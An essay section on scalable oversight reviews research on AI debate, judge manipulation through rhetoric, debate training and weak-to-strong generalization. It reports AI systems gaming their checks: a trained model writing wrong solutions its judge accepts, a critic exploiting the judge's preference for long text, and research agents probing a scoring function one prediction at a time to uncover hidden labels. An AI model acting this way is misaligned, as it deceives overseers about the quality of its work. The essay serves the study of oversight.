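People can cheat more easily when they debate in ordinary language. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater picks a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong, argues that it is true, and repeats this many times. The argument is then likely to contain a false claim, but the debater may not know which one it is, and neither does the opponent.

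They illustrate this with a huge number that has factors nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove by another method that the number has factors, so one of these claims must be false. But anyone who could always tell which one was false could factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

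Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debaters to find flaws only if the argument is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Li and colleagues make robustness a rule of the debate. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her view, and names 66 that she says do. If most do not, at most 49 support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Ten of the 66 chosen at random would then include at least one of those 17 about 96 per cent of the time.

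If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper is enough to overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can win by pointing this out. They prove that this rule makes honesty the best strategy for both debaters on every question that can be split up robustly enough. The drawback is that Alice loses with any argument that depends on every one of many steps, even if all the steps are correct. Long derivations in physics often have this form. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better without a further assumption about how human judgement works.

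#### Debates with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. In the debates, people read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement about science or technology and the other a false one. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When only one model argued, for a side that might be false, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

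Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people who read the debates did only a little better than chance. They had also started well below 50 per cent, while those who heard from only one model had started slightly above it, so debate had more room to help. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. With AI judges, debate seemed to help some models and harm others.

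Rhetoric can undo part of this gain. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to bias how people read the rest. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric probably has less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for whatever sways its judge.

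Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The improvement came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique helped almost as much as a longer exchange.

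Very weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did slightly worse.

#### Training on debates

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found a small but significant benefit on reading questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a much more capable model. The model played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model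 read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder.

Without Bob, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train for too long.

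Bob also learned to cheat. In early trials his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited his critiques to 150 words, though this can also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake. They expect that without some such limit, debate training will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

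Weak-to-strong training uses no critics or arguments. A strong model learns directly from a weaker one's answers, in the hope that it will pick up what the teacher was trying to do without copying the teacher's mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a system that outdoes them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
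2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. For comparison, train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the small model to the ceiling that the large model covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 10/20, or 0.5. One that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

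The founding experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), trained OpenAI's GPT-4 on labels from a far weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80 per cent when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much worse on a reward model's task, predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

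A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in pretraining. Someone who knows English well can learn a style of writing from a book full of misprints without copying the misprints. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that the student's gain over its teacher is roughly equal to how much it disagrees with the teacher's labels after training. This kind of training therefore seems to bring out abilities the student already has more than it creates new ones.

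Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers works less well when the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern, or when the examples are unfamiliar. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that the strong model can become confidently wrong in the weak one's blind spots. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image recognition on pictures corrupted in 19 ways, and the strong model did worse than the weak one on 11 of them.

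The best recent result came from AI agents that did the research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four known methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on a full-sized production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

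The agents had a fitness function, since they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. They gamed it, some by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. A search can work out a hidden string in the same way from the number of correct bits. The researchers knew the subject well and had tried to make the test hard to cheat, but they had not foreseen any of the agents' tricks.

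### Can aided judges keep pace?

An optimist can argue that a judge's own ability will matter less and less, because flaws are usually easier to confirm than to find and critics improve along with the systems they criticise. Christiano tends to believe that confirming flaws is easier, though Wentworth doubts it. The optimist has good evidence from the scientists who confirmed flaws that human reviewers had missed, and from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which the judge stayed the same while the model it judged improved.

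A sceptic can answer that these aids have worked only where somebody had the correct answers. Nearly all the experiments used mathematics, code, puzzles or factual questions, because the benefit would have been very hard to measure otherwise. Calculating a PGR requires a ceiling, which in turn requires correct labels. Elasky and colleagues advise using debate when the critic is better than the judge, but it is hard to tell which is better without correct answers.

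The sceptic's claim is too strong. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to measure their results but didn't train on them, so debate can improve a model without using an answer key in training. But they also found that debate could go badly wrong until they adjusted its rules, and they could check the adjustment against the correct answers. Someone who used the same rules to train a model on military strategy would have to assume that they still worked.

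The optimist's case is most convincing for work that a judge can't follow as a whole but can check in pieces. Even then, the gap in ability between judge and system matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) similarly found larger gains when teacher and student were close in size. Developers might therefore use a chain of judges, each checking a slightly stronger system, although an early error could spread to all the later judges.

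None of the aids shortens a 15-year wait. A critic can point out that a teaching plan ignores children who change schools, but it can't report how the children turned out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on faults that existing tests could measure, and the paper cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

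When people disagree about which research direction is best, it sometimes helps to try them all. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that research may need variety more than taste. Their agents did best when each started in a different direction, and several succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Trying many directions works when a measurable result eventually shows who was right. Philosophy usually has no such result, so a model trained on philosophers' verdicts would learn which arguments philosophers already find convincing.
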